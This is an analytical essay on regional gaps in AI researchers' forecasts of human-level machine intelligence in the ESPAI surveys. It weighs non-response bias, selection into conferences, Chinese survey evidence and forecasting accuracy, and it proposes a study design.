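The largest regional difference in reply rates appeared when Zhang and colleagues wrote again to the people who had answered in 2016. Of the 84 who responded, 14% had studied in Asia and 30% in North America. Among those who did not respond, the shares were 29% and 20%. People who had studied in North America were more than twice as likely to respond as those who had studied in Asia.

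Zhang and colleagues also ran a multiple regression to predict who would answer. No single characteristic had a significant association with answering, but the characteristics together did predict it at the 5% level. The regression splits each region's effect between two overlapping variables (Asia and China, or North America and the United States), so a regional difference can remain even though neither variable is significant alone. Added together, the coefficients imply that someone who had studied in the United States was about 18 percentage points more likely to answer than someone of the same gender, citation count and PhD start year who had studied in China.

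The regression covers 472 people, though the team says it wrote to 352. The extra people may have started the 2016 questionnaire without finishing it, like the 54 extra respondents in the earlier check, but the team doesn't explain the number.

This second invitation also allows a rare test of whether people's forecasts affect their willingness to reply, because the researchers already knew what everyone had predicted in 2016. That year, the 49 people whose answers they could match had put the 50% date at 2062, compared with 2058 for all respondents by the same method. Those who replied again had therefore been slightly more sceptical than the rest.

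The smaller share of people who had studied in Asia is enough to explain a difference of that size. If they expected to wait a little over half as long as everyone else, cutting their share of the group by 15 percentage points would lengthen a 42-year wait by about four years. This leaves little sign that, within each region, people who expected human-level AI especially early or late were more willing to answer. However, with only 49 people, a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed, and all of them had already agreed to take one survey on the subject.

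### How different the non-respondents would have to be

Because most researchers did not reply, the gap among all those invited depends heavily on people whose views are unknown. On the log scale used in the regressions, if a share r of them replied, the gap among everyone invited is

r × (gap among respondents) + (1 − r) × (gap among non-respondents).

In 2016, r was 0.21 and the gap between North America and Asia in the regression was 1.05, so respondents contributed 0.21 × 1.05, or about 0.22, to the gap among everyone sampled. To cancel this, the gap among the other 79% would have to be −0.28. Since exp(−0.28) is about 0.76, non-respondents educated in North America would have to expect a wait for HLMI about a quarter shorter than the wait expected by non-respondents educated in Asia. If non-respondents from the two regions expected the same wait, a gap of 0.22 would remain, which means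 the overall wait expected by the North American group would be about 1.25 times that expected by the Asian group.

This calculation assumes that both regions had the same reply rate. With rates of 19% and 23% instead, the remaining ratio would still be between 1.22 and 1.28. The calculation also treats 1.05 as exact. Across the coefficient's 95% range, North Americans who did not reply would have to expect HLMI between 16% and 32% sooner than their Asian counterparts. The calculation compares average log waiting times among the invited authors, so it doesn't give the 50% dates of the group curves or cover researchers who never published at these conferences.

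The later surveys found smaller gaps, so a smaller reverse gap among non-respondents would cancel them.

| Survey | Reply rate | Ratio among respondents | Reverse gap needed among non-respondents | Ratio left if non-respondents agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, North America and Asia | 21% | 2.9 | 24% sooner | 1.25 |
| 2019, North America and Asia | 20% | 1.6 | 11% sooner | 1.10 |
| 2023, all other regions and Asia | 15% | about 1.6 | about 8% sooner | about 1.07 |

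The 2019 figure may even be too high. Only 289 of the 2,652 invited authors (11%) supplied a usable forecast. At that reply rate, a reverse gap of about 6% would be enough.

Low response rates could explain the gap only if, for some reason, non-respondents' forecasts differed from respondents'. The 2016 data suggest that about two-thirds of people within a region gave waits between a third and three times the typical one. If researchers from both regions actually shared the same range of views, differences in who replied would have to account for the 2016 ratio. Assuming the chance of replying rose or fell steadily with a person's forecast (on the log scale), about 30% of people from Asia who expected a third of the typical wait would have had to reply, compared with 12% of those who expected three times the typical wait. In North America, these percentages would have had to be reversed.

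If opinion affected replies only in Asia, the difference there would have had to be even larger, roughly 35% against 5%. It is hard to believe that forecasts of HLMI so strongly influenced whether people answered an email that did not mention HLMI.

A ratio of 1.6 requires a much smaller difference in reply rates. With an overall reply rate of 15% and views as varied as in 2016, reply rates of about 18% and 12%, again reversed between the regions, would be enough. Differences of that size are believable, so the reply rates alone cannot rule out that selection by opinion produced the gap in 2023.

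### Whether opinion could have affected who replied

Invited researchers had little information about the survey when deciding whether to reply. The 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress". It also named some of the organisers and linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have found out more. But opinion could have produced the gap only if expecting HLMI soon made the invitation more attractive to researchers who had studied in Asia and less attractive to those who had studied in North America.

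If recognising the organisers affected who replied, it more likely narrowed the gap than widened it. AI Impacts expects that people who studied in the United States are more likely than those who studied in Asia to recognise the team or its connections with groups concerned about AI risk. Researchers who share that concern would be more inclined to take part, and they probably expect HLMI sooner than average. Their replies would make the North American forecast earlier.

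In its 2022 invitations, AI Impacts tried different logos and affiliations, including Oxford University, AI Impacts itself and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit known for its work on the dangers of advanced AI. Every combination of logos drew replies from 8–9% of recipients before reminders, and the differences between affiliations looked like chance. AI Impacts cautions that this was not a careful experiment, because it was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. It does not report the results by region.

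A little direct evidence also comes from people who declined. The 2024 invitation included a link where they could give their reasons, and 12 did. Two said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, namely advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to "long-term" risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Twelve volunteers out of tens of thousands of recipients are too few to estimate how many people decline because of their views, but some clearly do.

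Payment could have affected the regions differently. Grace and colleagues offered the 2023 reward to everyone after a trial in which paid invitations drew substantially more replies than unpaid ones. However, they warned in the invitation that people in some countries could only have the money donated to charity, and the payment service refused to pay some participants. In countries where people could not receive the money, those interested in the subject would make up a larger share of respondents. If many of these countries were in Asia, and interested people there expect HLMI early, the reward could have made the Asian group's forecast earlier. The effect was probably small, because most researchers who had studied in Asia seem to have worked elsewhere.

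Few people left the 2023 survey after seeing the questions. Of the 3,270 people who opened it, 492 (15%) answered nothing, and 95% of the other 2,778 reached the end. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. In the 2022 survey, only 73% of respondents finished, so dropouts could have skewed its results more.

Enthusiasts for the subject were also too rare to explain the gap. In the article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. Even if all of them had studied in Asia, they would have made up only about a fifth of the Asian group in 2023. To produce a ratio of 1.6 on their own, they would have had to expect HLMI in about a tenth of the time that everyone else expected.

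Respondents differed from non-respondents in other ways. In 2016 they had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, and they had fewer citations. Women were 5.4% of respondents and 10.0% of non-respondents. In 2019, respondents again had less citation impact and were more likely to work in academia. In 2023, people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations replied 69% as often as invited authors overall. These differences affect how representative the surveys are, but they don't readily explain the regional gap. Neither seniority nor citations clearly predicted HLMI dates in any round that tested them, nor did working in academia in 2019.

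### Who becomes a conference author

Even if every invited author had replied, the surveys would cover only people who publish at certain venues. Until 2023 these were NeurIPS and ICML, two conferences that began in the United States and publish in English. Researchers who publish mainly in Chinese, Japanese or Korean journals, or who build AI products without writing papers, could not take part. A gap among conference authors would still be real, but it might not hold for everyone who studied computer science in Asia or North America.

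The difference could matter because authors from the two regions tend to reach these conferences by different routes. In 2019, 39% of respondents had taken their first degree in Asia, but only 9% had taken or were taking a PhD there. At least three-quarters of those with an Asian first degree had therefore gone elsewhere for a doctorate. In Zhang and colleagues' table, 53% of respondents did their PhD in Europe and 33% in North America, but those two labels are probably swapped, since the same table shows 54% working in North America and 33% in Europe.

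Students from Asia have often had to win a place at a foreign university, obtain a visa and move thousands of miles to become NeurIPS authors, while students from North America can do so without leaving the continent. People who make such a move for a career in AI may be unusually convinced that the field will soon achieve something important. If so, the Asian group would contain many people who expect HLMI early, while their former classmates who stayed at home or chose other careers might have the same expectations as North Americans.

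This kind of selection could have a large effect because so few graduates become conference authors. Suppose that, in one region only, people who expect HLMI sooner are more likely to be selected, and that the logarithms of expected waiting times follow a bell curve. If one person in five is selected, as with replies to the 2016 survey, the correlation between early expectations and selection would have to be about 0.6 to produce the full 2016 gap. If only one graduate in a hundred becomes a conference author, a correlation of about 0.35 would be enough. Selection into the conferences is therefore a more plausible cause of a large gap than selection by who replied, provided that early expectations do make people from Asia more likely to join the field.

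There is no direct evidence that students' views on HLMI influence whether they move abroad. Students also move for better-funded laboratories, higher salaries or a famous supervisor, and none of these reasons requires believing that HLMI is near. Some may have formed a view on HLMI only after starting their PhD.

The European results fit poorly with the idea that the effort of moving abroad selects for researchers who expect HLMI early. In 2019, 29% of respondents had taken their first degree in Europe and 33% worked there, so Europe did not lose researchers overall, though many may have moved in both directions. If the idea were right, researchers educated in Europe should have answered much like those educated in North America, but in 2016 they expected HLMI considerably sooner.

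Surveying researchers from more conferences has not revealed much selection by conference either. Two of the four conferences added in 2023, AAAI and IJCAI, are often considered slightly less prestigious than NeurIPS and ICML and cover a wider range of AI topics. The overall HLMI dates from the old and new venues differed by only about three months, so researchers who publish at the original two don't seem to have unusual views about HLMI. But all six venues are selective and international, and Grace and colleagues do not compare the regional gap at the old venues with the gap at the new ones.

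### Characteristics the regressions leave out

Conference authors from different regions may also differ in career stage, employer or subfield, and the regressions can account for only some of these differences.

| Characteristic | 2016 regression | Full 2019 regression |
|---|---|---|
| Career stage | Years since starting a PhD | Years since first degree |
| Citations | Included | Included |
| Conference | Not included | NeurIPS, ICML or both |
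| Employer | Not included | Academic or not |
| Subfield | Not included | Not included |
| Place of PhD | Not included | Not included |
| Current place of work | Not included | Not included |

Career stage is the easiest explanation to set aside, because the gap remains in both regressions after controlling for it. The 2019 variable for employer is a less thorough control, because it separates academics from everyone else but does not distinguish a company trying to build HLMI from one that uses machine learning to recommend films.

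The gap could partly reflect which areas of AI people educated in Asia choose to work in. Subfield is the most serious omission that survey data could fix, since the ESPAI questionnaires ask some respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest.

A single subfield could still account for the whole gap only if its share of the two groups differed greatly. If its members expected to wait half as long as everyone else, its share of the Asian group would have to be 68 percentage points larger than its share of the North American group to produce a ratio of 1.6. If they expected to wait a third as long, the difference would have to be 43 points. The same arithmetic applies to working for a particular kind of employer or having a PhD from a particular region. A characteristic that halved the expected wait could not fully explain the 2016 ratio of 2.9, even if everyone in the Asian group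 had it and nobody in the North American group did.

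## Evidence that tells the explanations apart

Optimism, habits of judgement and selection could all produce the same regional gap, so we can't tell from the forecast dates alone which of them did. But the explanations predict different things about researchers who stayed in Asia, researchers who moved to North America, and how the gap varies from one forecast to another. There is little evidence on these points, but it counts against some versions of each explanation.

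### Forecasts from researchers in Asia

If people who grow up in Asia learn to expect fast change, or to state high probabilities, researchers who work there should predict early dates for human-level AI in any survey. If the gap instead arises because researchers who expect human-level AI soon tend to move abroad and publish at the big conferences, those who stayed should not predict unusually early dates.

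The closest thing to a test is a survey of 1,032 people from China, which Zeng and Sun (2023) report in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*. The survey ran from May to July 2021. They published it openly and shared it through the messaging app WeChat, so its response rate is unknown. About 300 participants worked in AI, half as scholars and half in technology development. The rest came from other sciences, the humanities and other professions.

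Participants also forecast a different event. "Strong AI" in this survey covers both human-level AI, which can do everything people can and adapt to its environment, and superintelligence, which surpasses people in every respect. Unlike HLMI, strong AI need not be cheaper than human labour. Some participants thought it would require consciousness or emotions, which HLMI does not.

The most popular date was 2050, followed by "after 2120". More participants expected strong AI after 2050 than before it, so the median answer was probably 2050 or later, at least 29 years away. If the median was exactly 2050, these participants expected almost the same wait as the Asian group did in 2016, and a wait eight years shorter than all ESPAI respondents did in 2022. If it was decades later, they didn't expect strong AI any sooner than researchers elsewhere.

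Zeng and Sun's comparison doesn't support their conclusion that people in China expect human-level AI later than people elsewhere. They set the 89% of their participants who chose "after 2120" or any earlier date beside Toby Walsh's survey, in which AI experts thought human-level AI 90% likely by 2109 and roboticists by 2118. The 89% appears to be the share of participants who chose any date at all instead of "never", so it would be the same if all of them had chosen 2030.

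The survey also asked 63 people with honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies what level of animal autonomous AI could match before 2030. Only about 5% chose humans. The most common choice of animal was the fruit fly (21%), and 27% thought autonomous AI would not exist by then. These respondents are senior, and their best guesses about 2030 are weak evidence of the year by which they would give human-level AI a 50% chance, but nothing in their answers suggests unusually early expectations.

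A second Chinese survey covers students rather than researchers. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. They did not ask when AI would surpass humans, but half of the students agreed that it will one day be more intelligent than humans, and a third disagreed. Corvino and Li compare this with an estimate by the research group Rethink Priorities that 67% of American adults think this at least moderately likely. The answer scales differ, so the Americans may not be more convinced, but there is no sign that the Chinese students are. Yet 80% of the Chinese students thought AI would do more good than harm. A population can therefore be very hopeful about AI without being sure that it will overtake people, which is a problem for the view that hope produces early dates.

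Corvino and Li also say the earlier survey found that around 90% of participants expected strong AI only after 2120. That can't be right if 2050 was the most popular answer.

The two Chinese surveys show that comparisons between separate surveys are weak evidence. In the 2021 survey, 68% said strong AI poses an existential risk to humanity, while only 17% of the students surveyed in 2024 agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race. The samples, years and wording all differed, and together they moved the answer by about 50 percentage points within one country. Such differences could easily also explain a gap of ten or twenty years between a Chinese survey and an American one.

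Public debate is a poor guide to private forecasts. In Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, a participant in talks among Chinese, American and European experts writes that official Chinese statements on human-level AI tend to be more cautious than the American discussion, where people debate its arrival almost daily. But officials may be cautious for reasons unrelated to what researchers believe. Famous Chinese researchers' predictions of arrival dates would also be a poor guide, because journalists and conference organisers choose whom to quote.

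Evidence from outside China would help more. Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy runs foresight surveys of specialists on when they expect particular technologies, and South Korea has a similar programme. For a fair comparison, the survey would need to include a technology close to HLMI, and a group outside the country would have to answer the same questions.

### Place of education and place of work

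The published ESPAI forecasts are split by where respondents took their first degree. Splitting the Asian-educated group by where they work now would separate several explanations that are otherwise hard to tell apart. The table shows the forecast dates each explanation predicts, relative to those of people who both studied and work in North America.

| Source of the early dates | Studied and works in Asia | Studied in Asia, works in North America |
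|---|---|---|
| Outlook formed at home or at university | Early | Equally early |
| Mood of the country where a person works | Early | About the same |
| Habits of judgement that fade abroad | Early | In between, and later after more years away |
| People who expect HLMI soon are likelier to move | About the same | Early |

No published result fills in this table, but the 2019 survey makes it unlikely that only the current workplace matters, because at most about three in ten of its respondents educated in Asia still worked there. If only the workplace mattered, and everyone who had left gave the same dates as people educated in North America, the few who remained would have to produce the whole gap. To bring the group's average wait down to 62% of the North American one, they would have to expect HLMI in about 15 years, compared with 67 for people educated in North America.

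The requirement is somewhat weaker if many of those who left went to Europe, where forecasts were slightly earlier. Even then, a typical researcher in Asia would have to have expected HLMI in the mid-2030s, whereas the 2021 Chinese survey points to 2050 or later. The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. Whatever causes the gap, a large part of it seems to have persisted among researchers who moved.

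This argument is weaker for 2023 because the four venues added that year may have brought in more people who work in Asia. If half of the Asian group worked in Asia, that half would have to expect HLMI about 2.6 times sooner than everyone else to produce a ratio of 1.6, which is a large difference but no longer an implausible one.

The survey team could probably settle the matter without a new survey, by looking up where the 2023 respondents who studied in Asia now work. The full data contain 624 HLMI forecasts from these respondents. If the team can still link the forecasts to names, and half of these people have left Asia, a difference of about 20% between those who left and those who stayed would be detectable. Grace and colleagues have already looked up public information, such as employer type and citations, for a random sample of 369 respondents and compared it with their forecasts.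 But that sample would contain only about 90 HLMI forecasts from people who studied in Asia, so the difference would have to be a factor of about 1.6 to be detectable. These estimates, like the sample sizes below, assume that opinion varies within a group about as much as it did in 2016.

Grace and colleagues have also put anonymized data online. If the files include the country where each researcher works, anyone could make the comparison. A proper comparison would also need to include where they earned their doctorates, because some researchers in Asia spent years in North America before returning.

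### Why the gap varies from one goal to another

In 2016, the regional gap was wide for HLMI but almost absent for truck driving, which suggests that researchers agree about the near future but disagree about the distant future. We can compare a simple model of this disagreement with the job forecasts.

Suppose that both groups agree on how much progress each goal requires and how fast AI is advancing today. The North American group expects that pace to stay constant, so its dates measure the distance to each goal. The Asian group expects the pace to grow at a rate g, and reaches a goal at distance D after

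t = ln(1 + gD) / g years.

If the pace of progress grows by 5.5% a year (g of about 0.053), a goal that would take 74 years at a constant pace takes 30, which matches the HLMI gap. Dates for nearby goals barely change, because the pace has had little time to grow. The alternative explanation is that the Asian group expects every goal to be reached 74/30 times as fast. The table shows the Asian dates expected under each explanation, calculated from the North American dates and given in years from 2016.

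| Event | Faster by the same factor | Accelerating pace | Reported by the Asian group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 8 | 14 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 17 | 22 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 50 | 38 | 109 |
| Full automation of labor | 68 | 43 | 104 |

The acceleration explanation fits the forecasts for truck driving and retail reasonably well but fails badly for AI research. It predicts the biggest disagreement for the most distant goals, yet the two groups nearly agreed about when AI researchers' work would be automated, which both put more than a century away. A goal's distance therefore can't explain why the gap is large. The explanation that the two groups' forecasts differ by a uniform factor fails for almost everything except retail.

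The explanation based on generality fits slightly better. The two goals that cover all human work have ratios of 2.5 and 1.6, while three of the four single jobs have ratios below 1.4. The exception is retail, at 2.0. Two speculative reasons are that people in different countries picture a shop assistant's job differently, and that those who do most of their shopping online regard it as half automated already.

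The variation among the jobs may also be mostly noise. Their average ratio, including full automation, is about 1.4, and with a few dozen people per region, each of the five ratios could differ from that by chance. If so, there was one modest gap for all the job questions and a larger one for HLMI, though the difference between these two gaps is only borderline, given how uncertain both figures are. Thinking about particular occupations before giving a date for all of them may also have brought the regions' answers closer together.

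General optimism about technology should shorten every forecast, so it best fits a uniform ratio between the two groups' forecasts and is hardest to reconcile with the results for truck drivers and AI researchers. If optimism matters only where people lack direct evidence, it could fit the results for those two jobs, but it would still not explain the result for surgeons. Few machine-learning researchers know much about surgery, yet the ratio there was only 1.3.

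The truck result is weaker evidence against a habit of stating high probabilities than it might seem. Suppose a person thinks truck driving has a 50% chance of being automatable within ten years, but adds 15 percentage points to every answer. That person would appear to expect a 50% chance in just over seven years. Only people asked for probabilities at fixed years would show this effect, so averaged over both forms of the question, the regional dates would differ by about a sixth. That difference is too small for the 2016 survey to detect.

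Selection also fits the pattern, but for a different reason. If expecting HLMI soon made people from Asia more likely to enter the field or answer the survey, the sample would include too many Asian researchers with early HLMI dates. Their truck forecasts would be unusual only if HLMI and truck forecasts were correlated. Zhang and colleagues found no link in 2019 between people's HLMI dates and their dates for nearer milestones, so selection on HLMI should barely affect the other forecasts. The same reasoning supports any cause specific to HLMI, such as a difference in how people read "every task", but the retail forecasts are evidence against all of these explanations.

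The 2023 survey probably already contains better evidence on near-term forecasts. It collected around 250 estimates for each of 39 narrow tasks, but Grace and colleagues report them only for all respondents together. With the usual regional mix, nearly 100 people from Asia and over 60 from North America would have answered for each task. That is enough to detect a ratio of about 1.4 between the two groups' forecasts on one task, and much smaller ratios across all 39. If the Asian group also gave earlier dates for folding laundry and writing pop songs, the cause would have to be broader than a view of HLMI.

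### Whether either region has forecast better

None of the explanations shows which group is right. But if researchers educated in one region had a better forecasting record, their predictions might reflect knowledge more than temperament, which would be another explanation for the difference.

The whole sample's 50% date for HLMI was 2047 in 2023 and, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 2042 in 2024. Both are much closer to the Asian group's 2016 forecast of 2046 than to the North American group's forecast of 2090, which at first sight seems to support the Asian group.

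A forecast can match later opinion and still be inaccurate, because later opinion may also be wrong. Later opinion also changes quickly. In 2016, the Asian group's date for full automation of labor was about 2120, and the North American group's was about 2185. In 2022, the combined date for all respondents was 2164, which was closer to the North American date by more than 20 years. One year later, the combined date was 2116, only four years from the Asian date, although nothing had happened in between to make either 2016 forecast more or less accurate.

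If the later surveys are evidence that the Asian group had foresight about HLMI, they also favour the North American group on most of the job questions. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons than respondents had in 2016, and the North American group had given later dates than the Asian group for all three. Of the 18 narrow tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had moved later.

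The fact that HLMI has not arrived since 2016 is almost no evidence for either group's forecast. Depending on the shape of the curve, the Asian group, whose 50% date was 30 years away, would have given HLMI a 10% to 20% chance of arriving within ten years. The North American group, whose 50% date was 74 years away, would have given it a 2% to 9% chance. Both groups thought HLMI would probably not arrive by 2026, so its absence favours the North American forecast by a ratio of no more than about 1.15 to 1.

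The forecasts for truck driving can't show which group is more accurate either. The Asian group's 50% date fell in the summer of 2026, and the North American group's falls around the turn of the year. Both groups gave nearly the same chance that machines could do the job by now, so they will score nearly the same whether or not machines can.

Retail is the only job that could soon show which group's forecast was better. The Asian group gave a 50% chance that it could be automated by 2026. The North American group gave the same chance for 2036, which implies a 20% to 29% chance by 2026. If machines can do the job today, the Asian group gave the actual outcome about twice the probability that the North American group did, and if they can't, the North American group gave it about one and a half times the probability that the Asian group did. Either result would be modest evidence, because the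 Asian group considered both outcomes equally likely.

Shops and haulage firms still employ people in 2026, but this doesn't settle which result applies, because the question was whether machines *could* do the whole job better and more cheaply. A chatbot that answers customers' questions or a till without a cashier does part of a salesperson's work, and a truck that drives itself along one motorway does part of a driver's. A fair verdict would need a test of the complete job at a known cost, judged by people who don't know which region made which forecast.

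The 32 narrower tasks in the 2016 survey offer a better test than any of these, because respondents expected most of them to become feasible within ten years. Grace and colleagues noted at the time that such forecasts would provide evidence about how reliable individual experts are. That decade ended in the summer of 2026. Each task has only a handful of answers from either group, but the tasks drew about 1,200 forecasts in all, probably several hundred from each region, which is enough to compare the two.

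The result would depend heavily on the mix of tasks. The 2016 respondents expected a machine to match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 34 years. Eight years later, DeepMind's AlphaProof won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is a different contest, for school pupils, but suggests that the forecast was much too late. The respondents also expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee within six years, yet in 2023 researchers still listed this among the tasks likely to become feasible in the next ten years. A group that gives early dates for everything would score well on mathematics and badly on laundry. Scoring the two kinds of task separately would show whether either region could tell which tasks would come sooner or just tended to give early or late dates.

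### A study that could decide

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists selection and question wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. Either could explain the regional gap, so a study of its cause would have to vary both deliberately.

The 2023 data alone could show whether the regional gap comes from a habit of stating high probabilities. If it does, the gap should appear only in the fixed-years question, which gives respondents years and asks for probabilities. The 624 forecasts from Asia and 414 from North America were split at random between this form and one that gives probabilities and asks for years. That is enough forecasts to detect a much smaller difference between the forms than the habit would produce if it explained the whole gap. The analysis would take an afternoon if the public files record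 region and question form.

A new study should keep the random assignment of question form and also assign language at random. For example, researchers who read both Chinese and English could be randomly given one version or the other. The translation would need care, since Corvino and Li found no literal Chinese equivalent for "transformative AI" and used a phrase meaning "frontier AI" instead. Independent translators should turn each version back into English to check whether "unaided", "every task" and "more cheaply" keep their meaning. The questionnaire should also test whether people understood the definition, for instance by asking whether a machine that can do all human work at twice the cost would count as HLMI. If the gap disappeared among those who answered correctly, careless reading would be the most likely explanation.

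The sample should be large enough to compare countries. China, India, Japan and South Korea differ in language, economic growth and intellectual tradition, so separate forecasts for each would test explanations based on those differences. A study needs about 90 HLMI forecasts per country to have an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 1.6 between two countries' forecasts, and about 280 per country for a ratio of 1.3. At the 10% reply rate of the 2024 ESPAI round, getting 280 forecasts would take 2,800 invitations per country. Some countries may not have that many authors at the leading venues, so the organisers would have to recruit from national conferences too.

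Recruiting more widely would also reach people the usual sample misses. Portfolio reports that the ESPAI team thinks it has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from. If these companies employ more people from one region than another, or attract people who expect human-level AI soonest, leaving out their researchers could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

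Each respondent should report where they grew up, where they earned each degree, where they work now, their subfield and the year of any move. The year matters because a habit that fades abroad should be weaker in someone who left 20 years ago than in someone who left last year. Respondents should also answer both the HLMI question and several near-term ones, in random order, so that analysts can compare each person's distant and near-term forecasts. Some of the near-term questions should be about outcomes that will be known within two or three years, so that analysts can check how accurate each region's forecasts were.

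A survey that includes people in China needs more care over privacy than a purely American one. Corvino and Li kept answers anonymous but needed students' WeChat IDs to pay them, and they warn that people in China may give the answers they think are expected. Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive are less sensitive than views on regulation, but a separate payment system would remove the worry that answers could be traced to respondents.

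Finally, the organisers need to make a serious attempt to reach people who ignore the invitation. They could draw a random sample of non-respondents from each region, offer them far more money and ask only the HLMI question. If 90 people from each region answered and their forecasts showed the same ratio of 1.6 as the 2023 respondents', the estimate for everyone invited would be 1.6, with a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 2.1, and differences in who replies could no longer explain the gap. People who refused a second time would still be missing, so the organisers should spend their money on persuading nearly all of a small sample rather than a few people from a large one.
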